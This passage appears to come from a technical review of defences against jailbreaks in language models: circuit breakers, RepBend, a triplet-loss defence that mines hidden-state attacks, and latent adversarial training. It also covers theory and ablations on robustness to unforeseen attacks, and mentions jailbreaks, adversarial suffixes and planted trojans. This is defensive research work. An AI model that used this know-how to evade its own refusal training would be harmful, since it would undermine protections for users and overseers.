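$$L_{\text{RB}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert b' - b\rVert_2 - \alpha \lVert u' - u\rVert_2 - \beta\, C + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first two terms keep benign states in place and move harmful states away, now using Euclidean distance. $C$ is the average cosine similarity between the new states of different harmful requests, so the third term draws those states towards a single direction, ideally one that leads to a refusal. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's on benign text. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23.

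The second term in RepBend's loss has no lower bound. Moving a harmful state from distance 100 to 200 lowers the loss as much as moving it from 0 to 100. Simko and colleagues point out that training therefore has to stop at the right moment. Yousefpour and colleagues, who developed RepBend, report that it is sometimes sensitive to the weights on the loss terms. They apply it from layer 20 upwards because it worked best in the middle and later layers.

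Circuit breakers can count as a contrastive method. Simko and colleagues observe that the old and new states of a benign text form a positive pair, while those of a harmful text form a negative pair. But neither defence has a term that pushes benign and harmful states apart.

### The losses of the triplet defence

Simko and colleagues start from four aims for the new hidden states, and compare the three defences on them:

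| Aim | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign states stay near their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful states leave their old positions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful states gather together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benign and harmful states move apart | No | No | Yes |

The triplet defence pursues them with two triplet losses. Let $\bar{u}'$ be the mean of the new harmful states in a batch. For benign text $i$ and harmful text $j$,

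$$L_{\text{benign}} = \max\big(0,\ d(b'_i, b_i) - d(b'_i, \bar{u}') + m_b\big)$$

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ d(u'_j, \bar{u}') - d(u'_j, u_j) + m_h\big)$$

In the benign loss, the anchor is the new benign state, the positive is its old position and the negative is the harmful mean. In the harmful loss, the anchor is the new harmful state, the harmful mean is now the positive, and the negative is the anchor's own old position. The full loss averages each of these over the batch and adds the divergence penalty on benign text:

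$$L = 0.5\, L_{\text{benign}} + 0.4\, L_{\text{harmful}} + 0.9\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The margins are $m_b = 500$ and $m_h = 1500$. A benign state that lies 50 from its old position and 400 from the harmful mean has a loss of 50 − 400 + 500 = 150. A harmful state that lies 300 from the mean and 1,000 from its old position has a loss of 300 − 1,000 + 1,500 = 800. The harmful state's loss reaches zero when it is 1,500 farther from its old position than from the mean, which gives training the stopping point that RepBend lacks.

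Simko and colleagues use an equal mix of Euclidean and cosine distance for $d$. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so the cosine part hardly matters with margins this large. Unlike FaceNet's representations, hidden states do not lie on a sphere of fixed radius, so a model could meet the margins partly by making its harmful states longer. Zou and colleagues often saw harmful states grow dramatically longer in their own models, although their loss does not control length directly.

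Both earlier losses turn out to be special cases of this one, if one leaves out RepBend's divergence penalty. Setting some of the distances to zero gives circuit breakers. For RepBend, the proof has to turn a similarity between pairs of states into a distance from their mean. For $n$ states scaled to length 1, with mean $\mu$, the average cosine over all pairs is

$$C = \frac{n\lVert\mu\rVert^2 - 1}{n-1}$$

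The similarity of harmful states depends only on the length of their mean, which grows as the states point in more similar directions. Making them more alike is therefore the same as drawing them towards their mean direction.

The triplet defence thus deliberately encourages the kind of collapse that ruined some of the image models, but only among harmful states. If every harmful request leads to roughly the same state, the model cannot give a detailed answer to any of them. The benign loss discourages a general collapse. If every state were at one point, the distance to the harmful mean would be zero and the benign loss would be at least 500, whereas it is at most 500 in the original model, where no benign state has moved.

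### The mining loop

For training data, Simko and colleagues randomly drew 10,000 benign samples from UltraChat, a large set of ordinary conversations, and 10,000 harmful samples from two safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Both safety datasets include jailbreak prompts as well as plain requests, so the defence trains on attacks written as text even without mining. Mining adds attacks on hidden states.

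The attack is a small module that applies a linear map to the hidden state between two layers. Training alternates between the module and the model:

1. *Place a module.* The procedure picks a random layer from 0 to 20, inserts a new module there and trains it until it converges. The module's training loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in known harmful answers, so a lower loss means that the model has become likelier to give those answers.
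2. *Collect harmful states.* The model processes a batch of harmful texts, and the procedure records its hidden states at layers 20 to 31. Recordings with the module active make up 30% of the harmful examples. The other 70% come from the same kind of text without the module.
3. *Update the model.* The triplet losses and the divergence penalty change the weights of a set of low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to a model whose original weights stay fixed.
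4. *Update the module.* At every other training step, the module gets one further update of its own, so that it keeps working as the model changes.

After 30 steps, the procedure discards the module and starts again at another random layer. A full run of 1,100 steps uses 37 modules. If all 21 layers are equally likely, three or four of them will probably never have a module. Simko and colleagues vary the layer so that training covers a wider range of harmful states.

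Recording the states at layer 20 and above, at or after the point of attack, shows how the model processes the change. For example, if a module alters the state at layer 5, fifteen more layers process the result before the first recording.

Training Llama 3 8B with mining takes up to 12 hours on one H200. Zou and colleagues trained for 20 minutes on an A100, an older and slower processor. The triplet defence also trains for about seven times as many steps, so mining does not account for the whole difference. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required may keep the method from scaling to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

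The benign loss uses the mined states only as part of the mean of the harmful states, which serves as its negative, while the harmful loss uses each mined state individually as an anchor. For example, if a benign state is at 0 on a line, seven plain harmful states are at 600 and three mined ones are at 100, the harmful mean is at 450. With a margin of 500, the benign loss is 0 − 450 + 500 = 50 if the benign state has not moved. An ordinary triplet loss with one of the mined states as the negative would be 0 − 100 + 500 = 400. Averaging therefore removes most of the mined states' effect on the benign loss. The harmful loss in this example pulls each mined state from 100 towards 450, away from the benign state.

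That example assumes that plain and mined states share a batch. Simko and colleagues do not specify whether the 30% applies within each batch or across batches. If some batches contain only mined states, the mean in those batches would be at 100, and the mined states would have their full effect on the benign loss.

Another problem is that the harmful loss may fall without any improvement in the defence. The old position $u_j$ comes from the frozen original model, apparently without the module, while the new state $u'_j$ comes from the model under attack. Part of the distance between them may therefore come from the module's own change to the state, and that part also lowers the loss.

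### Likelihood is not resemblance

The hard negatives of Simko and colleagues are supposed to resemble benign states, but the module's training loss depends only on how likely the harmful answers become. It includes no benign states and no measure of distance. The mined states are certainly adversarial, but whether they also resemble benign states, as the definition of hard negatives requires, has to be tested empirically.

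The internal states of a model complying with a harmful request plausibly resemble, at least somewhat, those of a model answering an ordinary question, because the two tasks are similar and both states lack whatever leads to a refusal. But an attack may also reach a harmful answer through states that resemble neither benign nor plain harmful ones. The published procedure makes this easier because it sets no limit on how far the module can move a state.

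Simko and colleagues report no distances between mined and benign states. They do compare how far the defence moves the states of harmful texts with how far it moves the states of the same texts rewritten with random capital letters or translated into five languages. This tests whether the defence treats different forms of the same harmful content alike.

Yousefpour and colleagues measured the distance between the hidden states of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts at every layer, in the original Llama 3 8B and after RepBend training. The two groups were close together in the original model and farther apart after training, especially in the later layers. But the prompts were ordinary dataset prompts and the hidden states were not attacked, so the measurement cannot show whether an attack brings harmful states closer to benign ones. A direct check would compare the distance from each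 mined state to its nearest benign state with the same distance for harmful states that were not attacked, at layers 20 to 31.

Training the module on resemblance would also have a drawback. The easiest way to make a harmful state look benign may be to remove its harmful content, which would produce a false negative. The likelihood loss guards against this because a state that leads to a harmful answer is harmful by any practical standard. A loss that combined both goals could favor states that resemble benign ones but still lead to harmful answers.

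Until someone measures the resemblance, any benefit from the mining step is evidence that training on attacked hidden states helps, but weaker evidence that the benefit comes from hard negatives as Simko and colleagues define them.

### Latent adversarial training

Hidden-state attacks do not need a contrastive loss to be useful in training. *Latent adversarial training* is ordinary adversarial training with the attack moved from the input to a hidden layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which computes the hidden state at one layer, and a second part $g_\theta$, which computes the output from it. The training problem is then

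$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the desired output, and PGD again searches for the change $\delta_i$ within the budget $\varepsilon$. The attack is *untargeted*, so any departure from the desired output counts as success.

In their language-model experiments, Casper and colleagues attacked layer 4 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers while training the model on 10,000 examples of desirable text. This stage includes no harmful text, so there are no negatives. That fits their aim of protecting models from failures that developers have not foreseen and so have no examples of. They attack hidden states because a failure that is hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger there, though they do not expect real attackers to have this access.

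An attack on hidden states can produce states that no input could cause. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage because the attack can go beyond the inputs developers would think to try, but they also try to keep it from straying too far. They limit its size and clip the attacked values to the range that occurs in the current batch without an attack. The published mining loop has no comparable safeguard. Casper and colleagues still found it hard to choose the size limit in a principled way, because a given distance in a hidden layer has no obvious meaning.

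They also trained models on random changes of the same size, as a control that helps to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of any disturbance to the hidden states. Simko and colleagues include no such control among the variants of the triplet defence they compare.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made the attack targeted. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The attack optimises a change to the hidden states that makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Training uses the same loss with the two answers swapped, so the model learns to refuse even while the attack pushes it to comply. Ordinary conversations are also used to help preserve the model's other abilities, either as extra training examples or through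 a divergence penalty like the one in the triplet defence.

In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues attack layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer. They change the hidden states only at the positions of the request, because the attack and the model train on different answers to the same request, and a change at the answer positions would not carry over from one to the other. The module of Simko and colleagues is not restricted to the request positions. It applies one linear map to every text, whereas latent adversarial training computes a separate change for each example.

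Simko and colleagues credit Casper and colleagues with the idea behind their mining step, but their module's goal is closer to that of targeted latent adversarial training, since both use attacks that make specific harmful answers more likely. That method compares two answers during training and lets the model arrange its hidden states in any way that produces the refusal. The triplet losses specify where harmful states should lie relative to each other, their old positions and benign states, but not what the model should write when it reaches a harmful state. A model trained with them may refuse or produce gibberish, and Simko and colleagues warn that the gibberish can also appear when the model mistakes a benign request for a harmful one.

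## What theory says about protection against new attacks

Training against one attack is certain to protect against another if the first attack could have made every change that the second one makes. Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered versions of an input $x$ that the training attack may produce, and $T(x)$ the set open to the new attack. Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be a model's average loss when the attacker picks the worst version from each set. The worst case in a smaller set cannot exceed the worst case in a larger set that contains it, so for any model $f$

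$$T(x) \subseteq S(x) \text{ for every } x \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_T(f) \le L_S(f)$$

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call an attacker *foreseen* if it is limited to the perturbations allowed in training, and *unforeseen* if its set of allowed perturbations is strictly larger. By this definition, a new search algorithm that stays within the pixel limit used in training is foreseen, even if nobody had thought of it when the model was trained.

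This containment argument holds for any architecture and training method, with or without hard negatives. But the changes allowed in training must include every change the new attacker can make, the training attack must find the worst of those changes, and the new attacker must seek the outcome the training loss penalises.

### How each condition can fail

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard photograph dataset, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Suppose the attack used in training can change each value by up to 8/255, and a new attacker can make any change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. If the attacker spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over all the values, each moves by 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, well within the training limit. If the attacker spreads it over only 100 values, each moves by 0.5/√100, or about 12.8/255, and a guarantee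 for changes within the training limit no longer applies. An evenly spread change of this length must cover about 254 values or more to stay within the limit.

The changes allowed in training do not include all of the new attacker's changes, even though they can be much larger overall. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the new attacker's limit of 0.5. But the new attacker can put the whole 0.5 into a single value, so covering all its changes would mean raising the training limit to 0.5 for every value. That would not work, because changes of that size can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey.

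For language models, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a guarantee with the same weakness. The guarantee caps a model's vulnerability at one minus its robustness, but only for attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original input. Jailbreaks and prompt injections, which plant instructions in text that the model processes, go beyond that distance. The paper offers an empirical model for these attacks instead of a proof, on the grounds that vulnerability often rises as robustness falls.

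Even when the changes allowed in training include every change an attacker can make, a network can remain vulnerable if the training attack misses the worst ones. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network on MNIST handwritten digits against three kinds of pixel change at once. It seemed to resist all three, but attacks that did not use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. The first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and a small change to each of them stayed below the threshold. A larger change to a few pixels could cross it, but the gradient below the threshold was zero, so PGD, the training attack, had no gradient to follow and missed these changes.

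The guarantee also applies to the average over all possible inputs, but networks are trained on only a sample. In another of Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, networks trained against two attacks reached 100% accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images. On new images, when the attacker could choose the more damaging of the two attacks, the best network's accuracy was 61.1%.

Protection also depends on the attacker's goal. Contrastive losses are especially vulnerable to a change of goal because they measure distances rather than whether the system accepts a pair. For example, if a face recogniser has the positive at distance 0.4, an attacked negative at 0.7 and a margin of 0.2, the triplet loss is max(0, 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.2) = 0. But if the system accepts any pair closer than 0.8 as the same person, the attacker still gets in. A chat model trained on attacks that elicit known harmful answers has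 a similar gap when an attacker wants it to leak private data, because its training loss didn't measure leaks.

### The argument applied to hidden states

Latent adversarial training is appealing because making a whole region of hidden states safe would protect against every prompt that leads into that region. A role-play prompt and a translated prompt, for example, have too little text in common for any practical limit on text changes to include both, but they may put the model into similar internal states on the way to the same harmful answer. Casper and colleagues expect the method to work because a network's later representations are more compressed and abstract than its inputs.

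Hidden-state attacks are a relaxation of input attacks. An attacker who can set layer 4 freely can produce any state there that a change of input can, as well as some states that no input produces.

However, Casper and colleagues limit and clip the changes that the training attack can make. The containment argument therefore holds only if every state that a new prompt can cause falls within those limits, and nobody knows in advance how far a new jailbreak will move the state. The distance may not even be well defined for a rewritten prompt, because it usually has a different number of tokens and its states do not line up with the original's position by position.

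Theory does not predict which layer should give the best coverage. A later layer may represent more attacks similarly, but it leaves fewer layers after it to correct the result. Casper and colleagues settled on a relatively early layer in language models by trial and error, which is a little surprising if the benefit comes from abstraction.

One of their experiments suggests that developers can't assume coverage. They planted eight trojans, hidden triggers that each cause a fixed nonsensical output, in Llama 2 7B and then trained the model on ordinary text without the triggers. Latent attacks removed the trojans better than attacks on the input vectors with text from one dataset, but worse with text from another. Some settings of either method entrenched a trojan further. Since the triggers stayed the same, whether the latent attack reached the relevant states seems to have depended on details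 that a developer couldn't check without knowing the triggers.

### Transfer between models is a different problem

A result in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) appears to count against the hidden-state argument. Attacks on pixels or prompts often work on models other than the one they were made for, but the paper found that attacks on representations mostly do not.

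The argument starts with a network that computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation and the vector $w$ reads the output from it. A second network uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the readout $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input harms both equally. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, and these amounts can be very different. In two dimensions, for example, the first network might read its output from the first coordinate of its representation and the second network from the second coordinate. Adding 1 to the first coordinate of each representation then changes the first network's output by 1 and does not change the second network's output.

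For the strongest attack of a given length on the first network, the share of the harm that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

If $Q$ is random and the representation has $H$ dimensions, $R$ averages zero and its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. This is about 1.2% for 4,096 dimensions, a common width for language models with around 8 billion parameters. Half of the time, the transferred attack pushes the output in the wrong direction.

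Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, but their experiments agree with the theoretical model. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starts. Pixel attacks worked nearly as well when transferred between classifiers, while hidden-layer attacks lost most of their effect. For language models, they optimised 80 vectors placed before the prompt, which rarely increased harmful output in other models. The same kind of attack did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model with different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between representations from pairs of these versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models developed separately. The results of the language-model attacks varied a good deal between random seeds, so the exact rates are uncertain.

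All this concerns one attack on several models, whereas protection against new attacks concerns several attacks on one model. Two prompts given to the same model pass through the same weights, with no rotation between them, so Gupta and colleagues have not refuted the hidden-state argument. They have not supported it either, because two prompts can reach harmful answers through quite different states of a single model. In their simplified network, only movement along $w$ has any effect, so every successful attack pushes in the same direction, but a real model has many more layers after the attacked one and may have many harmful directions.

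The result matters for mining because hidden states mined from one model are probably poor training examples for an unrelated model. A saved hidden-state attack can also stop working merely because training has shifted the representation. For example, rotating all the hidden states and adjusting the later weights to match would defeat the saved attack without changing the model's answer to any prompt. The triplet defence partly guards against mistaking such a shift for progress, because it keeps updating its attack module and holds benign states near their old positions. Testing the finished model with old hidden-state attacks provides no such safeguard.

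### A bound based on feature variation

Where containment fails, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal offer a weaker guarantee. They split the model into a feature extractor $h$ and a classifier $g$ that works on its output. The *variation* of the features under a threat model $N$ is

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

For each input, this takes the two permitted versions whose features lie farthest apart, measures the distance between them, and averages over inputs. If the new set $T$ contains the training set $S$, then

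$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

$\sigma$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change as that output changes. The bound holds because the worst input in $S(x)$ and the worst input in $T(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so on average their features are at most $V(h,T)$ apart and their losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma V(h,T)$. With a variation of 0.3 and $\rho\sigma = 2$, a loss of 0.4 under the training attack can rise to at most 1.0 under the new one.

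The right-hand side contains the variation under the new attack, which the developer cannot measure. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore assume an *expansion function* $s$ such that $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor that training could produce. The function must be zero at zero and increase from there, so a low enough variation under the training attack ensures a low variation under the new one.

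Such a function does not always exist. If training uses only unaltered inputs, $V(h,S)$ is zero for every network, however unstable its features are, so it gives no information about $V(h,T)$. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that a linear expansion function links pixel limits of different sizes and norms for linear feature extractors whose sensitivity does not differ too much between directions, but they have no proof for neural networks. They measured both variations in 315 saved versions of their networks for each of two training attacks, and in every comparison a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. One comparison added changes of Euclidean length 0.5 to a training limit of 8/255, the pair in the worked example, so features may remain stable under changes left out of training. But a line fitted to these networks is not guaranteed to hold for others, and the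 comparisons did not include fog or warping.

Reducing the variation helps somewhat in practice. When Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal added a penalty on the variation to the training loss, one network's accuracy against the worst of several attacks rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. They warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the loss under new attacks poorly.

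A later version removes the requirement that one set contain the other. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, work with the *logits*, the scores that a classifier gives to each class before turning them into probabilities. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the average greatest distances that two attacks can move the logits from their values on the clean input. The difference between the two losses is then at most

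$$M\,(r_1 + r_2) + D$$

where $M$ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits and $D$ allows for having only a sample of inputs. This applies to any two attacks, but training can reduce only the movement that it can measure. If the known attack moves the logits by 0.5 and the new one by 4, eliminating the first movement lowers the sum only from 4.5 to 4, unless it happens to reduce the second as well. In their experiments there was often some such benefit, and penalising the movement caused by plain random noise also improved initial resistance to new attacks. Part of the gain may thus come from general smoothness and not from anything specific to an optimised attack.

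One theoretical result for language models extends protection to a larger attack budget than the one used in training. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies attacks that append an adversarial suffix to the prompt. In a simplified model with linear attention, the bound on the error depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths in testing and training. If the attack suffixes become four times as long, the training suffixes need to be only twice as long to keep this ratio the same. The result covers longer suffixes but not other kinds of attack, such as role-play prompts or translation.

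### Whether hard negatives reduce variation

Variation measures how far an attack can move one input's features. A loss that treats the attacked image as a positive, as RoCL does, directly reduces variation by pulling the image's features towards those of the original. Pushing a hard negative away from a different example does not necessarily reduce variation.

Suppose the anchor is at 0 on a line, the positive is at 0.4, and an attack moves a negative from 1.2 to 0.6. With a margin of 0.5, the triplet loss is zero once the attacked negative is at 0.9 or beyond. Training could achieve this by limiting the attack's effect, so that it moves the negative only from 1.2 to 0.9. It could also shift the clean negative to 1.5, so that the attack still moves it by 0.6 but leaves it at 0.9. The loss is zero in both cases, but only the first reduces the variation.

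Hard negatives may also help by moving classes farther apart, which lets a classifier change more gradually between them and allows a smaller $\sigma$ in the bound. Accuracy depends on how far an attack moves the logits relative to the gap between them. For example, if the top two logits differ by 3 and an attack can move the logits by a Euclidean distance of at most 2, the gap can shrink by at most 2√2, or about 2.83, so the prediction doesn't change. Doubling all the features doesn't help, because it doubles both the distances between classes and the variation. A language model's hidden states can grow in this way.

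The triplet defence can reduce variation more directly, through its harmful loss rather than the negatives. This loss pulls the mined states together. If it also does this for attacks outside the training set, different forms of a harmful request should end up close together. One could test this by comparing models trained with and without mining, using the variation of harmful requests under several held-out attacks divided by their distance to benign states.

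Low variation alone does not show that a model is good, because it limits only the difference between losses, and even a collapsed network has no variation.

### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some problems no training method can give robustness to two attacks at once. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals the label most of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is the label times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One attack can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, and the other can change any features as long as the sizes of the changes add up to no more than 2.

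The first attacker can shift every weak feature of a +1 example by $2\eta$, which makes those features look like the weak features of a −1 example. The second attacker can reverse the strong feature of a −1 example. Both altered examples then have the weak features of a −1 example and the strong feature of a +1 example. They are statistically identical, so any label the classifier gives them is wrong for one of the two. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

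With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.02, adding up the weak features gives the right label about 98% of the time. The second attacker barely affects accuracy, because it changes a typical total of 200 by only 2. The first attacker shifts the total by 400 and reduces accuracy to about 2%. Relying on the strong feature instead protects against the first attacker but not the second. But this conflict depends on the attackers' budgets. If the first attacker's limit were a quarter as large, the sum of the weak features would still give the right label about 84% of the time under that attack, and about 98% under the other.

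Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to small changes to every pixel conflicts with robustness to small rotations or shifts of the image. They caution that the data distributions in their proofs are much simpler than real data, and the conflict is milder on photographs. On CIFAR-10, their best network for two kinds of pixel change had 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between them. Separate networks, each trained and tested against one of the attacks, reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so without any conflict a single network could have reached 66.2% against both.

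A network that withstands two attacks separately can still be vulnerable to a mixture of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker pixel change with a smaller rotation or shift, accuracy on MNIST fell from 83.8% to 62.6% for a network trained on both. Mixing two kinds of pixel change on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. They prove that for linear classifiers, mixing two kinds of pixel change does no more damage than the worse of the two alone, but mixing pixel changes with rotations can.

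The theorem covers every classifier, so training on hard negatives cannot get around it where its conditions hold. A method that kept the logits unchanged under both attacks would satisfy the bound of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, but in Tramèr and Boneh's example it would have to be about as inaccurate on clean inputs as on attacked ones. Attacks on a language model's hidden states and attacks on its prompts may or may not conflict in this way, depending on whether some features of a harmful request survive both. Neither theory establishes whether any do.

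## Experiments that switch the mining step on and off

A new defence usually differs from an older one in several ways. Compared with circuit breakers, for example, the triplet defence uses a different loss, different training data and about seven times as many training steps. If it lowers the attack success rate, any of these differences could be the reason. To isolate the effect of mining, researchers have to train the same model twice and change only the mining step.

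The choice of replacement for the mined examples also matters. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) makes an unusually clean comparison, although it covers ordinary hard negatives and accuracy, not attacks. The mining run continues training a target-detection encoder on all the known targets and the 5,000 pieces of clutter that the encoder scores as most target-like. The control replaces the mined clutter with 5,000 pieces drawn at random and is otherwise identical. Over three random seeds, mining changed the number of false alarms by −12 ± 139. Only one measure differed by more than its margin of error, and it slightly favoured the random control.

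Without that control, the effect of rebalancing the training data would have been attributed to mining. The paper's explanation for the result is that the encoder already separated targets from clutter almost perfectly on its training data, so the hardest examples there were not the ones that would be hard in a new location. This explanation also applies to unseen attacks, because the hardest examples that a training attack can find may have little in common with those a different attack will find.

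### Nearest and random negatives in image classifiers

*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) added a triplet loss to the adversarial training of image classifiers. The anchor is an attacked image, the positive is a clean image of the same class, and the negative is the clean image from another class that is nearest to the anchor in the batch. The negatives are ordinary hard negatives, since the attack alters only the anchor. The control picks the negative at random.

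On CIFAR-10, with a pixel limit of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps, the accuracies were:

| Training | Clean images | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| With triplet loss, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| With triplet loss, nearest negative | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

When the attack uses one start, most of the gain seems to come from the triplet loss, and choosing the nearest negative adds only 1.65 points. With 20 starts, the gain from the triplet loss with random negatives almost disappears, and choosing the nearest negative adds 4.48 points, so testing with only the weaker one-start attack would have hidden most of the benefit of mining.

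Roughly two thirds of the 4.48-point gain from nearest negatives reflects higher accuracy on clean images. Under the stronger attack, the model with random negatives keeps 56% of its correct answers, and the model with nearest negatives keeps 58%. If the second model had also kept 56%, it would still have scored about 48.5%.

Mining helped less on the other datasets. Under the attack with 20 starts, it added 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.66 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues also varied the number of candidates searched for the nearest negative. Robust accuracy against single-start PGD rose from 49.94% with one candidate to 50.71% with 250, then varied between 50.20% and 51.22% as the number grew to 2,000. Each training step took over three times as long with 2,000 candidates as with one. They conclude that very hard negatives hurt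 performance, but the differences are about one point and each setting has only one reported result, so the evidence for a peak is weak.

They also tested the full method against attacks with other kinds of limit, but left the random-negative version out of that test. The test therefore can't show whether mining helped against attacks not used in training.

Li and colleagues made a coarser comparison by switching the whole triplet loss on and off. After ten rounds of training a cat-and-dog classifier against gradient attacks, the loss lowered its error rate under FGSM, a familiar attack, from 11.6% to 8.3%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model and was not used in training, the loss lowered the error rate from 96.2% to 93.1%, leaving the model almost defenceless.

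### Asymmetric InfoNCE with and without its weights

A 2022 ablation by Yu and colleagues is the image experiment closest to a test of adversarial hard negatives. They modified AdvCL, an adversarial contrastive training method, to treat attacked images as hard negatives for other images. The modified loss gives more weight to negatives that are more similar to the anchor, and it includes the correction for false negatives. They trained the network on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, froze it, trained a linear classifier on top and attacked the result with 20 steps of PGD.

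| Version of AdvCL | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and correction | 81.34% | 52.96% |
| Correction only | 76.93% | 50.01% |
| Weights only | 81.52% | 51.61% |
| Neither | 81.35% | 51.00% |

Removing the weights lowers robust accuracy by 2.95 points and clean accuracy by 4.41 points. Yu and colleagues take this drop as evidence that treating attacked images as hard negatives plays a key role. But the version without weights is also worse than plain AdvCL, which has neither the weights nor the correction. The correction apparently does harm on its own, and part of the weights' effect is to undo that harm.

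Adding the weights alone to plain AdvCL raises robust accuracy by 0.61 points, and adding both the weights and the correction raises it by 1.96. The 1.96 may be slightly high, because the same paper's main results list 52.61% for the combined version, which would make the gain 1.61 points. When Yu and colleagues instead retrained the whole network on attacked images after the contrastive stage, the combined version gained only 0.72 points.

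All four versions train on attacked images, so the comparison tests how strongly the loss should push close images apart, not whether training on attacked images helps. The weights also apply to clean images that lie close to the anchor. A version that gave extra weight only to attacked negatives would separate the effect of weighting them from the effect of weighting close clean images.

The main test uses PGD, the same type of attack used in training, but the appendix includes tests with other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gain from the combined version is smaller under AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. With a linear classifier on a frozen network, robust accuracy was 43.48% for plain AdvCL and 43.68% with hard negatives, a difference of 20 images out of 10,000.

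The results on CIFAR-100 are better, and they include an attack on the colour channels, which changes images in a different way from the attack used in training. The fairest comparison is probably the one where the linear classifier was also trained on attacked images, because clean accuracy was then almost the same without hard negatives (47.45%) and with them (47.32%). Hard negatives raised robust accuracy from 27.29% to 29.79% under a PGD attack with restarts, from 20.09% to 21.52% under AutoAttack, and from 24.98% to 27.84% under the colour attack. The gain against the colour attack was about as large as the gain against PGD.

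The appendix results for two more attacks, one that changes a single pixel and one that warps the image, are hard to interpret. In the same comparison, plain AdvCL's reported robust accuracy against the single-pixel attack is 72.80%, far above its clean accuracy of 47.45%. Reported accuracy under warping also exceeds clean accuracy in several cases. If images misclassified before the attack count as errors, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images. The scores may cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, or some other subset. Hard negatives improved the warping score in all three ways of training the classifier, but lowered the single-pixel score in two of them.

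### The triplet defence with and without mining

Simko and colleagues trained the triplet defence on Llama 3 8B with and without mining. Mining replaces 30% of the plain harmful states with attacked ones, while the losses, their weights and the number of training steps stay the same. The comparison is therefore fairly clean, although the mined version uses more computation and there is no control with random changes to the hidden states.

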